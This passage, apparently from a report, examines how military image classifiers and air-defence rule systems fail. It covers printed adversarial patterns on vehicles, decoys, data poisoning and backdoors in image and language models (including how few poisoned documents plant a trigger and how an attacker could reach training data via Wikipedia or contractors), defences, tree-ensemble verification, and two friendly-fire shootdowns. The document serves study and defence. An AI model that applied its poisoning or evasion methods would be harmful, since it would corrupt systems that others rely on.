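| Scene and design | Optimised pattern, pasted into images | Random pattern, pasted into images | Optimised pattern, printed and filmed |
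|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, roof sheet | 71% | 29% | 66% to 80% |
| Side street, ground strips | 81% | 22% | 25% and 57% |
| Car park, roof sheet | 88% | 51% | 25%, 49% and 79% |

The roof sheet kept its full digital effect in the side street but lost between a tenth and nearly three quarters of it in the car park, depending on the car and the light. The ground strips worked better than the roof sheet in digital tests but worse outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest this is because small placement errors spoil a pattern beside the car, while a roof sheet moves with the car. The paper averages its digital and outdoor results slightly differently, so the comparison is approximate. The paper's text gives reductions of up to 85%, but the largest in its results is 80%.

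A lower score hides a car only if it falls below the detector's cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, a car that normally scores 0.9 goes undetected once the pattern cuts its score by about 44%. By that standard, the average reduction would have hidden the car in nine of the eleven combinations of car, pattern and conditions. The team printed only optimised patterns, which weakens the experiment. In the car park, a random pattern pasted into the images cut scores by 51%, more than the printed sheet did on two of the three cars. Some of the outdoor effect may therefore have come just from covering the roof.

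Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at the RAND Corporation, tried a similar attack in the Californian desert and failed. They targeted four versions of another common detector, Faster R-CNN. Their patterns worked on screen. They measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false detections. One version scored 0.45 on overhead images of cars, and the larger of two patterns reduced that to zero. They then fixed a printed pattern, four feet square, to the roof of a Jeep and laid others along its route, while a drone followed, mostly at 400 feet. In 22 videos, they found no frame in which a pattern worked as intended.

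The patterns did cause false detections in close-up phone photographs, so printing had not ruined them. The team suspects the problem was scale. They optimised the patterns on satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres, so a pattern 160 pixels wide represents something 48 metres across, but they printed it on a sheet 1.2 metres wide. In a digital test, shrinking one pattern to 89.5% of its size removed its effect.

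The two results are compatible, because the Adelaide team gave the attacker much more help. It knew the street, the height of the camera and the model, and it optimised a pattern for all three at its printed size. The desert team optimised its patterns on public datasets and tested them somewhere else. It also left out random rotation and, for all but one pattern, random resizing, which might have made the patterns more robust. The desert test therefore doesn't rule out such attacks, as the team acknowledges, but it does suggest that an attacker needs to know roughly how the enemy will view the target. An army guarding a depot could fly its own drone over the site and prepare patterns for that view, but a convoy commander has little idea of the height or angle from which a drone will appear.

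Neither test gives much reason to think printed patterns would work against satellites, although Du and colleagues present their work as a warning about satellite imagery. At 30 centimetres per pixel, their roof sheet would cover about four pixels by three, too few to preserve its optimised design of 200 by 160 pixels. Each ground strip would be narrower than one pixel. Radar responds to shape and material, so ink on paper does almost nothing, and an attacker has to alter the echoes with metal reflectors or a transmitter. Patterns computed on finished radar images are still far from being objects that anyone could build.

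Woo and Lee add newer digital results but no outdoor experiment of their own. Their figures for physical attacks match those of Du and colleagues, whom they cite next to the figures.

### Decoys and camouflage

Hartnett and colleagues argue that an optimised pattern deserves serious attention only if it works at least about as well as simple camouflage or a decoy. An attacker could defeat a stop-sign detector with a computed sticker, but could also just put a bag over the sign. The researchers did not test camouflage or decoys, so their argument rests on how much effort each method takes the attacker rather than on a measured comparison.

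Woo and Lee's digital figures provide some support for it. Their detector's mean average precision was 56% on clean images. An optimised roof pattern lowered it to 6%, and a random pattern of the same size lowered it to 20%. The random pattern, a sheet of coloured squares made without any knowledge of the model, thus caused a drop about 70% as large as the optimised one did. Simulated weather without any pattern lowered the score to 34%. Woo and Lee conclude that optimisation is the main cause of the drop. Their objectness measure supports this, since the optimised roof pattern had two and a half times the effect of the random one on it, but the conclusion is hard to reconcile with the detection figures. In the desert team's digital tests, by contrast, random patterns did much less harm than optimised ones, probably because they covered a patch of the scene and seldom the vehicles themselves.

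Evidence from Ukraine suggests that cheap methods can fool classifiers, though none of it comes from a controlled test. One example is the drone maker Ihor Matviyuk's trouble with camouflaged targets. In 2022, Ukrainian officials said that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles, but the copies may have fooled Russian drone operators rather than software. Russian crews also laid car tyres across the wings of parked bombers. In 2024, the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that this makes it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft, but nobody has published how often it worked.

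A decoy does not need to exploit a flaw in the classifier, because a model that labels a realistic dummy "launcher" is doing what its developers trained it to do. Suppose an army has 20 real launchers and sets out 60 dummies, and the enemy's software flags 90% of the launchers and half of the dummies. The software produces 18 correct alerts and 30 false ones, so its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 37.5%. Training it on more images of launchers will not help much. Training it on images of the dummies might, but only until the army changes them.

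Unlike a decoy, which has to fool the software and then the analyst, an optimised pattern can work by fooling the software alone. A garish sheet on a car's roof would not fool a person, but it can stop the software from passing the image to one. This advantage grows as armies rely on software to screen footage that nobody else watches. For now, nets and dummies deserve most of a defender's attention because they are cheap, require no access to the model, and can fool people as well. Optimised patterns are a more serious concern at fixed sites and wherever the enemy may have captured a copy of the detector.

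### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the training data, long before the battle, so that the finished model errs in a way the attacker chose. In one form, called a backdoor, the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger. For example, an attacker might add photographs of tanks with a certain symbol on the turret to an image collection and label them "tractor". A model trained on that collection may learn to label any tank with the symbol a tractor, while still labeling other tanks correctly. Tests on ordinary images won't reveal the backdoor, because none of them contains the symbol.

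Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a language model stays nearly the same as the model and its training data grow. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more data. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, each consisting of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

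With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger made models of every size produce gibberish, while 100 were not enough. The trigger worked about as well on the largest model as on the smallest, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. For the largest model, the poison made up 0.00016% of the training text. The team also poisoned the later, much smaller stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples still mattered most, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

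The finding has limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, which the team chose partly because it is easy to measure. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to make models write insecure code or ignore their safety training, and that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened one of the backdoors the team tested. The team did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into a usable product.

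*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports a backdoor that survived three further stages of clean training in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and almost never appeared without the trigger. However, the poison made up 0.1% of the training data, a share more than 600 times as large as in the 13-billion-parameter model, and the study counted a success if the backdoor appeared at least once in 32 attempts. Writing the poisoned documents a second way produced a much weaker backdoor. Neither study shows that a few hundred documents can plant a lasting backdoor in a finished product.

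Anthropic considers access to training data the main obstacle for attackers. The number of documents is a smaller obstacle, because someone who could guarantee that a single web page would enter a training set could make that page longer. Access through the public web may be easier than it sounds. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of a common training set, well above 0.1%.

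These results apply to military language models to the extent that those models are built on public text. They don't show how many images would poison a target classifier. A military image set is usually smaller, and the armed forces collect much of it with their own sensors, so an outsider has fewer ways to tamper with it. Contractors are one possible route, since Souly and colleagues warn that an adversary could infiltrate the firms that prepare data for the later stages of training.

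An enemy can also corrupt training data without infiltration, because it controls what its own vehicles look like. American staff retrained a model overnight in 2022. An army that expected its opponent to do the same could, hypothetically, mark every truck in a conspicuous convoy with the same white panel, let the new model learn the panel as a shortcut for "military truck", and then remove it. Rapid retraining is the best remedy for unfamiliar conditions, but it also gives the enemy some influence over the training set.

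### Defences and their cost

The most direct defence is adversarial training. At each step, developers generate adversarial examples against the current model and train it to label them correctly. This takes more computing time and usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

The linear model shows why adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. Each of its 10,000 pixels provides a faint clue, a shift of about 0.005 in brightness, and an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.01 can reverse every clue. Suppose the model could also measure the vehicle's length, which the attacker cannot alter. A model that used only length would be right 90% of the time, with or without an attack. One that used the pixels would be right about 98% of the time on clean images and 2% on altered ones. Adversarial training makes the model rely more on length. In this example, the length-only model makes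 fewer mistakes overall only if the enemy alters more than about 8% of the images, so the right choice depends on an estimate of how often attacks will occur.

The protection may also be narrow, because a model trained on faint changes to every pixel has not been trained on camouflage nets. Owotogbe and colleagues note that new attacks appear regularly and that researchers frequently find ways around existing defences. For aerial detectors, Woo and Lee recommend training with patterns on and around vehicles, varying the backgrounds so that the model relies on the vehicle's shape, and checking successive video frames for oddities. If a pattern prevents the model from detecting a truck in some frames but not others, that inconsistency may indicate an attack.

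A certified bound is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit can alter the label. In the linear model, changing each pixel by at most ε can move the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which is 1.0 when ε is 0.01. Any truck that scores above 1.0 is therefore guaranteed to keep its label, but only about 2% of trucks score that high. If ε is 0.001, the guarantee covers about 95% of trucks.

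The exact calculation is usually impractical for large neural networks, so one common method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes the most frequent label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label appears with probability p, no change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32. The invisible change of 0.01 across 10,000 pixels has a size of 1.0, about three times too large for the guarantee to cover. More noise can extend the guarantee, but it also makes images harder to classify. In any case, a limit on the total change to an image offers little comfort against a net or a roof sheet, which can change the pixels it covers almost completely.

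Using several independent sensors protects against a wider range of tricks. A printed sheet that confuses a camera is unlikely to change a vehicle's heat or its radar echo. The drawbacks depend on how the software combines the sensors' results. Suppose each of two sensors detects 90% of real vehicles, raises a false alarm on 5% of empty scenes, and makes its mistakes independently of the other. If both must agree, they find 81% of the vehicles, with false alarms on 0.25% of empty scenes. If either is enough, they find 99%, with false alarms on almost 10%. Requiring agreement helps against decoys but makes it easier to hide a vehicle, because the enemy has to fool only one sensor. Accepting a detection from either sensor makes hiding harder but helps decoys. A dummy with a heater and metal reflectors might fool both a thermal sensor and a radar.

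DARPA has funded work on both defences and attacks. Its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), announced in 2019, sought defences that would hold against broad classes of attack and supported shared software for testing them. Some of its funding went to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the free library that Hartnett and colleagues used to make their patterns. A later programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), aims to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. It focuses on battlefield systems and on attacks that are feasible in the field, including physical patterns and poisoned data.

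The desert experiment is a good argument for field testing, because patterns that had reduced a detector's score to zero on screen had no effect from 400 feet. A red team could learn more by filming a random sheet and an ordinary camouflage net beside each optimised pattern. Neither team of experimenters made that comparison outdoors.

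## How decision trees and fixed rules fail

Beyond the image classifier, software in the decision chain uses a few measurements, such as an aircraft's speed and height, and experts can write its rules themselves. These rules also fail, often for reasons that a careful reader could have found in them beforehand.

### How rules label an aircraft

An air defence system keeps a short row of values for each track. Radar supplies the speed, altitude and heading. Receivers that pick up the aircraft's radar emissions help narrow down its type, and the system also records whether the aircraft answered an IFF challenge with a valid code. High speed, low altitude and a heading towards the defended base all fit an attack, while a valid code strongly suggests a friendly aircraft.

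In *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher modeled this task from studies of how US Navy crews do it. Their cues for aircraft also include airline corridors, the aircraft's origin, how close it will pass, and whether it is flying in coordination with others. Roux and van Vuuren (2008) write in *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* that operators typically share the work with computers because the operators must judge threats and assign weapons quickly and under stress.

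Software can apply the cues as a decision tree, or it can assign points to each suspicious value and compare the total with a cut-off. Experts who write a tree by hand draw on doctrine and experience, so someone has chosen each threshold, usually for a reason. A learned tree gets its thresholds from data. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual procedure, in which the algorithm tries every measurement and every threshold halfway between two neighbouring values in the data, keeps the test that best separates the labels, and repeats the search within each branch.

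One common score for a test is its information gain, which is the drop in entropy (a measure of how mixed the labels are):

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of hostile tracks in a group. Suppose the data contain four friendly aircraft flying at 300, 350, 400 and 430 knots and four hostile ones at 470, 500, 540 and 600. The mixed group has an entropy of 1. A threshold of 450 knots separates the labels perfectly, for a gain of 1, while a threshold of 415 leaves one friendly aircraft among the hostile ones, for a gain of only 0.55. The algorithm therefore picks 450, though that speed has no special significance for aircraft. Without the hostile aircraft at 470 knots, the threshold would have been 465.

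Unlike a learning algorithm, an expert can write a rule for a situation that has never occurred. The algorithm can find patterns that no expert has noticed, including accidental ones.

### A friendly aircraft returns to base

Consider an invented tree with four tests:

1. Has the aircraft returned a valid IFF code? If so, label it friendly.
2. If not, is it heading within 20 degrees of the base? If it isn't, label it unknown.
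3. If it is, is it below 10,000 feet? If it isn't, label it unknown.
4. If it is, is it faster than 450 knots? If so, label it hostile. Otherwise, label it unknown.

The rules look sensible because a low, fast, inbound aircraft without a code is what a battery commander fears most, but a friendly fighter returning to land can also match them. For example, a fighter might approach at 8,000 feet and 460 knots, heading 5 degrees off the direct line to the base. Its transponder, the radio that answers IFF challenges, works, but the aircraft's body blocks the reply as it banks, so the tree labels it hostile.

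At 440 knots, the tree would have labelled the same aircraft unknown, and a crew might respond very differently to that label. If the radar's speed measurements are off by up to 15 knots, an aircraft flying at a steady 445 knots can change from unknown to hostile between updates. Slowing down also cannot get the aircraft correctly labelled "friendly", because the tree gives that label only to aircraft that pass the IFF test.

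The missing reply is the more serious problem. Suppose the software stores the IFF result as 1 for a valid code and 0 for everything else. A zero could mean that the battery sent five challenges and received no reply, that nobody sent a challenge, that the software attached the reply to a neighbouring track, or that another unit's report arrived with the field empty and the program filled in the default. The first test treats all of these as "no", so the operator sees "hostile" in every case. No warning appears, because the program is running as written.

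These zeros carry very different amounts of information. Suppose 200 friendly aircraft return to the base in a month and two enemy aircraft attack it. The battery challenges them all and receives no reply from 5% of the friendly aircraft or from either enemy. Of the 12 aircraft that fail to answer, two, or 17%, are hostile. If nobody sent a challenge, the lack of a reply gives no information, and the hostile share stays at two in 202, or 1%. Speed, height and heading can add to the suspicion, but they are of limited help because friendly aircraft also come in low and towards the base when they land.

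Armed forces know that IFF replies can go missing. ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), a manual for four US services, addresses situations that could hinder the use of Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF. Friendly forces have also shot down returning aircraft. A Patriot battery shot down a British jet on its way back from a mission in 2003, and the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American one in 2024.

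Learned trees can have the same fault, where it is harder to see. XGBoost, a popular program for building large sets of trees, sends a record with a missing value down whichever branch gave better results in training. If most training tracks with an empty IFF field were hostile, perhaps because the crews who recorded them filled in the field only for friends, the trees will treat an empty field as a sign of hostility.

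The simplest repair is to give the first test three outcomes: valid code, no answer to a completed challenge, and no completed challenge. Another is to use a method that can leave some belief uncommitted. Lloyd Hammond, of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, applied one such method, evidential networks, to threat evaluation and called its much greater mathematical complexity a notable drawback. The complexity would presumably also make the logic harder for a crew to check.

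### New cases and conflicting rules

The invented tree also fails on cases its author never considered. It labels a cheap attack drone flying inbound at 100 knots and 500 feet as "unknown", because the author set the speed test with jets and missiles in mind. An engineer can change that line in a minute. But if the new line labels as "hostile" every slow, low, inbound aircraft without a code, it will also mislabel light civilian aircraft and the army's own drones.

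Adding rules can create conflicts between them. Suppose one rule labels any aircraft with a valid code friendly, and a later one labels any aircraft hostile if it carries an enemy type of radar. An allied fighter bought from the enemy before the war will trigger both. The software has to give one rule precedence, and if nobody chose which, the order in which programmers wrote them may decide it. Reviewers who read the rules one at a time may miss the conflict, because each rule can be sensible by itself. Twenty yes-or-no conditions have just over a million combinations, so people cannot check them all by hand, although software can.

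### Measuring how close a track is to another label

For a single tree, an engineer can calculate exactly how much a track would have to change before its label did. Each leaf, which is an endpoint of the tree, corresponds to a box: a range of allowed values for every measurement. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, find the smallest change by checking every leaf:

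r* = min over leaves with a different label of [ max over measurements of (distance from the track's value to the leaf's range) ]

The distance is zero for any measurement that already lies within the leaf's range. To compare knots with feet, the engineer first divides each measurement by its full range, here 1,000 knots, 50,000 feet and 180 degrees. For the returning fighter at 460 knots, the results are:

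| Leaf | What would have to change | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown (slow) | Speed, down by 10 knots | 0.01 |
| Unknown (high) | Altitude, up by 2,000 feet | 0.04 |
| Unknown (not inbound) | Heading, by 15 degrees | 0.08 |
| Friendly | IFF result, from 0 to 1 | 1.00 |

The smallest distance is 0.01, or 10 knots. The answer is exact, and the time to find it grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

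The formula can still mislead, because it measures how far a number must move but not how easily that happens. Suppose the battery had received the fighter's reply. Every leaf with another label would then require the IFF result to change from 1 to 0, so r* would be 1.00, the largest value possible, even though a single lost reply would change the label.

Engineers can correct for this by setting a separate limit on how much each measurement may change. *Treant* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) builds trees around a formal description of what an attacker can do, and reports that the trees were accurate and nearly insensitive to attack on three public datasets. For air defence, the description would have to cover accidents, such as a blocked antenna, as well as enemy action.

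### Why many trees are harder to check than one

Learned systems often combine many trees into an ensemble. In a random forest, an algorithm trains each tree on a different random sample of the data. In boosting, it adds trees one at a time, each correcting the combined errors of the trees already added. Each tree outputs a number, and the sum determines the label. Tracks are tabular data (rows of measured values), and *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) cites studies in which tree ensembles outperformed neural networks on such data.

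A decision tree with eight leaves has eight cases to check, but a hundred such trees have 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, a number with 91 digits. Most of these combinations are impossible because they require contradictory conditions, such as an aircraft flying both above 450 knots and below 400, but someone still has to work out which ones are impossible.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that finding the smallest change to an input that changes its label is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponentially growing running times in the worst case. Their proof starts from the classic puzzle of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions such as "A or not B or C". They turn each condition into a small tree that outputs +1 if the condition holds and minus the total number of conditions if it fails. With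 13 conditions, one failure contributes −13 and the other twelve trees add at most 12, so the sum is positive only if every condition holds. Anyone who could quickly find an input with a positive sum could therefore quickly solve the puzzle, which computer scientists have failed to do for decades.

Finding the smallest change that makes a tree ensemble fail is hard in the worst case, but the researchers wrote a solver that did so exactly for ensembles that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. The boosted trees and the random forest misread at most 0.25% of the test images, about as few as a neural network did. But on 100 images that every model had labelled correctly, the tree ensembles needed the smallest changes to fail, by all four ways of measuring a change. For the neural network, the researchers had only the best attack they could find, so an even smaller change may fool it. But the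 tree ensembles also failed after smaller changes than a simpler model for which the solver found exact answers.

They then hardened the boosted trees by adding altered images to the training data at each of 1,000 rounds. They added over 11 million images in all, each with up to 28 of its 784 pixels changed. The new model was slightly more accurate and much harder to fool by changing a few pixels, but it was easier to fool with every other kind of change they measured, such as a faint change to all the pixels.

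To make decision trees more robust, Chen and colleagues changed how the training algorithm chooses each threshold. It assumes that every training value may shift by up to a set amount in the worst direction, and picks the threshold that does best under that assumption. In an illustration with ten points, the ordinary threshold classifies 80% correctly, but an attacker can reduce that to zero, while the robust threshold stays at 70% whatever the attacker does. The table shows the boosted ensembles for which they could calculate the exact smallest input change that alters a prediction, with every input scaled from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the ordinary model first and the robust one second.

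| Dataset | Inputs | Accuracy | Average smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 10 | 96.4% / 97.8% | 0.201 / 0.406 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 77.3% / 78.6% | 0.047 / 0.114 |
| cod-rna (genetic data) | 8 | 96.5% / 88.0% | 0.034 / 0.054 |
| ijcnn1 (a competition dataset) | 22 | 98.0% / 95.9% | 0.031 / 0.037 |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 784 | 99.8% / 99.7% | 0.064 / 0.315 |

Robust training helped every time, but the nearly fivefold gain came on images, where hundreds of pixels repeat much the same information. The two medical datasets have fewer than 160 test cases each, so their gains in accuracy amount to about two patients. On the two large tables of measurements, which are more like air tracks, the margin grew by 59% and 19%, while accuracy fell by 8.5 and 2.1 points. Nobody has published such figures for a military threat evaluator.

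Checking has also become faster. In the verification paper that gives the leaf-by-leaf method, the same four researchers and two colleagues from Google showed that an ensemble is much easier to check when it has few inputs. For 100 trees with eight leaves and four inputs, their worst-case bound is about 6.6 trillion steps, which a computer can still handle. For larger problems, they calculate a guaranteed minimum instead of the exact answer. On one ensemble of 200 trees that reads handwritten digits, they proved that 78% of test images keep the correct label under any change of up to 0.2 per pixel. This took 12.6 seconds per image instead of about ten minutes. According to *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020), the method can stall after a few steps because each step is exponentially harder than the one before.

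Another approach is to build ensembles that are easy to check. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) keeps the thresholds of different trees far apart, so that a small change to one measurement cannot change the output of several trees at once. Checking then takes little more time than reading through the trees. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the idea to boosting.

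Ensembles can also contain a fault that few experts would write by hand. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) searched for places where a label flips and then flips back within a tiny range, as if a system labelled aircraft unknown at 448 and 452 knots but hostile at 450. Someone could at least defend a single hard threshold at 450 knots. They found such glitches in almost every published model they examined. One was in a model they had trained to detect breast cancer, where the predicted risk dropped and then rose again as a warning sign steadily increased, which three oncologists confirmed made no medical sense. Detecting glitches is as hard in theory as the evasion problem, though the team's tool usually handled ensembles of up to 1,000 trees within about an hour and a half.

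Recent results on hardening are mixed. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested tree ensembles on computer security data against a random-search attack that needs only the model's scores. In one case, retraining on altered examples prevented a collapse, but accuracy under attack was only 32% at medium strength and 7% at full strength. A random forest that detects phishing performed worse under moderate-strength attacks after the same retraining.

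### What a proof can cover

The best argument for decision trees is that people can read a small tree from end to end, and software can check a tree of any practical size against a written requirement. Flying a thousand simulated aircraft past a system shows testers only how it handles those thousand, whereas a solver covers every possible input and either proves that the requirement always holds or finds an example that breaks it.

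Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, checked models that predict where the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. The models use four measurements from each of 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand. Kumar set four requirements, including that stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk, and that a site with weak shaking, far from any riverbank or similar drop, must not be classed as dangerous. An ordinary boosted tree ensemble was right 82.5% of the time but broke all four requirements.

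Constraining the direction of the shaking's effect on the prediction fixed that requirement, but it cut accuracy to 69.3% and left the other three unmet. These constraints act on one measurement at a time, so they can't express a condition that combines distance with shaking. A different type of model, with all four inputs constrained, met three requirements at 67.2% accuracy, not far above the 58% a model would score by always predicting no slide. None of the 33 variants he tried met all four requirements with accuracy above 80%. A common method of explaining predictions would not have exposed the faults, because it sometimes ranked the measurement causing the fault as the least important of the four.

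The training data contained only four sites that were both far from a drop and weakly shaken, so the model's predictions for such sites barely affected its accuracy score. A threat evaluator is likely to have a similar gap, because friendly aircraft returning fast, low and silent are rare in any set of recordings. A solver can find errors in these gaps as easily as elsewhere, but only if someone has written a requirement that covers them.

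Because of that condition, a proof can fail to protect anyone. Two sensible requirements for the invented tree are that it never label an aircraft with a valid code as hostile, and that it always label a fast, low, inbound aircraft without a valid code as hostile. The tree meets the first, as its first test shows, and it also meets the second. Both proofs are correct, but the returning fighter is fast, low and inbound and has no valid code, so the second proof guarantees that the tree will mistakenly label it hostile every time.

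An engineer who thinks of the case can add a third requirement, that the tree must not label an aircraft hostile unless the battery has completed an IFF challenge. The solver cannot check this on the original tree, because the stored 0 does not record whether anyone sent a challenge. The programmers would first have to add that information as an input. The repaired tree would label an aircraft that nobody has challenged as unknown.

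A friendly aircraft with a failed transponder would still be classified as hostile, because its values can be identical to an attacker's. As with a civilian lorry carrying ammunition, only more information can separate the two cases, such as a flight schedule, an agreed return route or a voice call. Kumar acknowledges this limit and describes his requirements as necessary but not sufficient for a correct model.

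Readability helps most with finding cases that no requirement covers. In the invented tree, only one leaf labels an aircraft hostile, and it reads "no valid code, heading for the base, below 10,000 feet, above 450 knots". A pilot who reads that line may well recognise an approach he has flown. With 1,000 trees of 16 leaves each, the reader would face 16,000 fragments, none of which decides a label alone, so most of the benefit of readability would be lost.

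## Air-defence shootdowns traced step by step

The battery in that example mislabels a returning fighter because of one missing reply, but real shootdowns usually involve several faults. Investigators can often tell the faults apart because air-defence systems record what their radars measured and which buttons the crew pressed.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) draws on tapes from the ship's Aegis system, which a Navy laboratory used to reconstruct the flight second by second. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman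 of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added their opinions to his report.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Their ship was in a high-speed gun battle with Iranian boats when the airliner took off. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport, and intelligence reports had warned of an unusual assault over the 4 July weekend. Iraqi aircraft had attacked USS Stark by mistake the year before, and the Pentagon then told captains they did not have to wait for the other side to shoot first.

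| Time (GMT) | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New track, 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet | Treated it as "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 40 miles away, with a civilian IFF code | Announced an F-14 after reading a military IFF code |
| 06:51 | 28 miles away and closing | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
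| 06:52 | Climbing through 10,000 feet | Held fire at 20 miles |
| 06:53:45 | About 15 miles away and climbing | Began, shortly afterwards, to report a descent |
| 06:54:05 | Above 13,000 feet and climbing | Captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 13,500 feet, 8 miles away | Missiles hit the airliner |

Aegis tracked the airliner correctly throughout. Its designers had left the crew to judge what kind of aircraft it was, and the crew was suspicious from the start. Ships were under local guidance to identify every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", although the investigation lists ten civilian flights from Bandar Abbas for that day alone. Crist later ordered the guidance corrected.

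The F-14 label came from an operator at a separate IFF console, who picked up a Mode II reply with a code that intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The airliner had no Mode II equipment and was replying in Mode III, which civilian aircraft use. The console received replies from a distance that the operator set by hand, and the setting did not follow the aircraft as it moved. He had set it over Bandar Abbas, and atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so the reply may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. The military code soon disappeared, but the airliner was still labelled an F-14. Its speed did not reveal the error, because it was flying at 383 knots when the missiles hit and Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400.

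The crew also treated the aircraft's silence as evidence that it was hostile. Vincennes sent five warnings on a military distress frequency and four on the civilian one, and got no answer. Crowe blamed the airline's pilots for failing to listen and respond. But the Navy had briefed ships entering the Gulf that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military frequency. The investigation also found that the standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft a ship was calling, so a pilot who heard one might not have known it was meant for him.

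The false reports of a descent came from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer whose console displayed the aircraft's altitude as a number. The altitude was rising, but he repeatedly reported in gaps on the voice circuit, and eventually by shouting, that the aircraft was losing 1,000 feet per mile. Three others on watch supported him, though perhaps not independently. The officer who advised the captain on air defence had a readout directly in front of him but passed the reports on without looking at it. The captain was watching the gunboats and usually left such readouts to his operators. The ship's four large screens showed each track's position, course and speed, but could not show altitude in real time.

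A psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfilment" as the explanation: people who are sure of what is happening misperceive whatever contradicts it. This explanation fits the facts, but they arrived after the hearings had closed, and the tapes could not confirm it.

Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably did not settle the issue, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crowe had at first told the public that the plane was diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. He has a point, since a correct altitude would not have removed the F-14 label. However, the captain had already held his fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar emissions typical of an attacker, so contrary evidence could evidently change his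 mind. The descent reports began only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire, and a glance at the readout could have corrected them.

Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether a contact was ascending or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the cruisers' displays and that no officer or sailor faced disciplinary action.

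### A Tornado that matched the rules for a missile

The Vincennes crew believed something that their computer data contradicted, whereas a Patriot crew in Kuwait fifteen years later trusted computer data that was wrong.

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, and the Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, received no reply and fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry, which found eight groups of contributory factors.

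The software applied programmed criteria, including the track's flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply. These criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado starting a normal descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. This is the same kind of fault as a badly placed threshold in a decision tree, and a reviewer could have found it before the war by testing the criteria on ordinary landing approaches.

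The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed. Ground staff had tested its encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it had answered any challenge during the mission. There was a procedure for pilots with a broken IFF, but a crew who did not know about the fault would not have used it.

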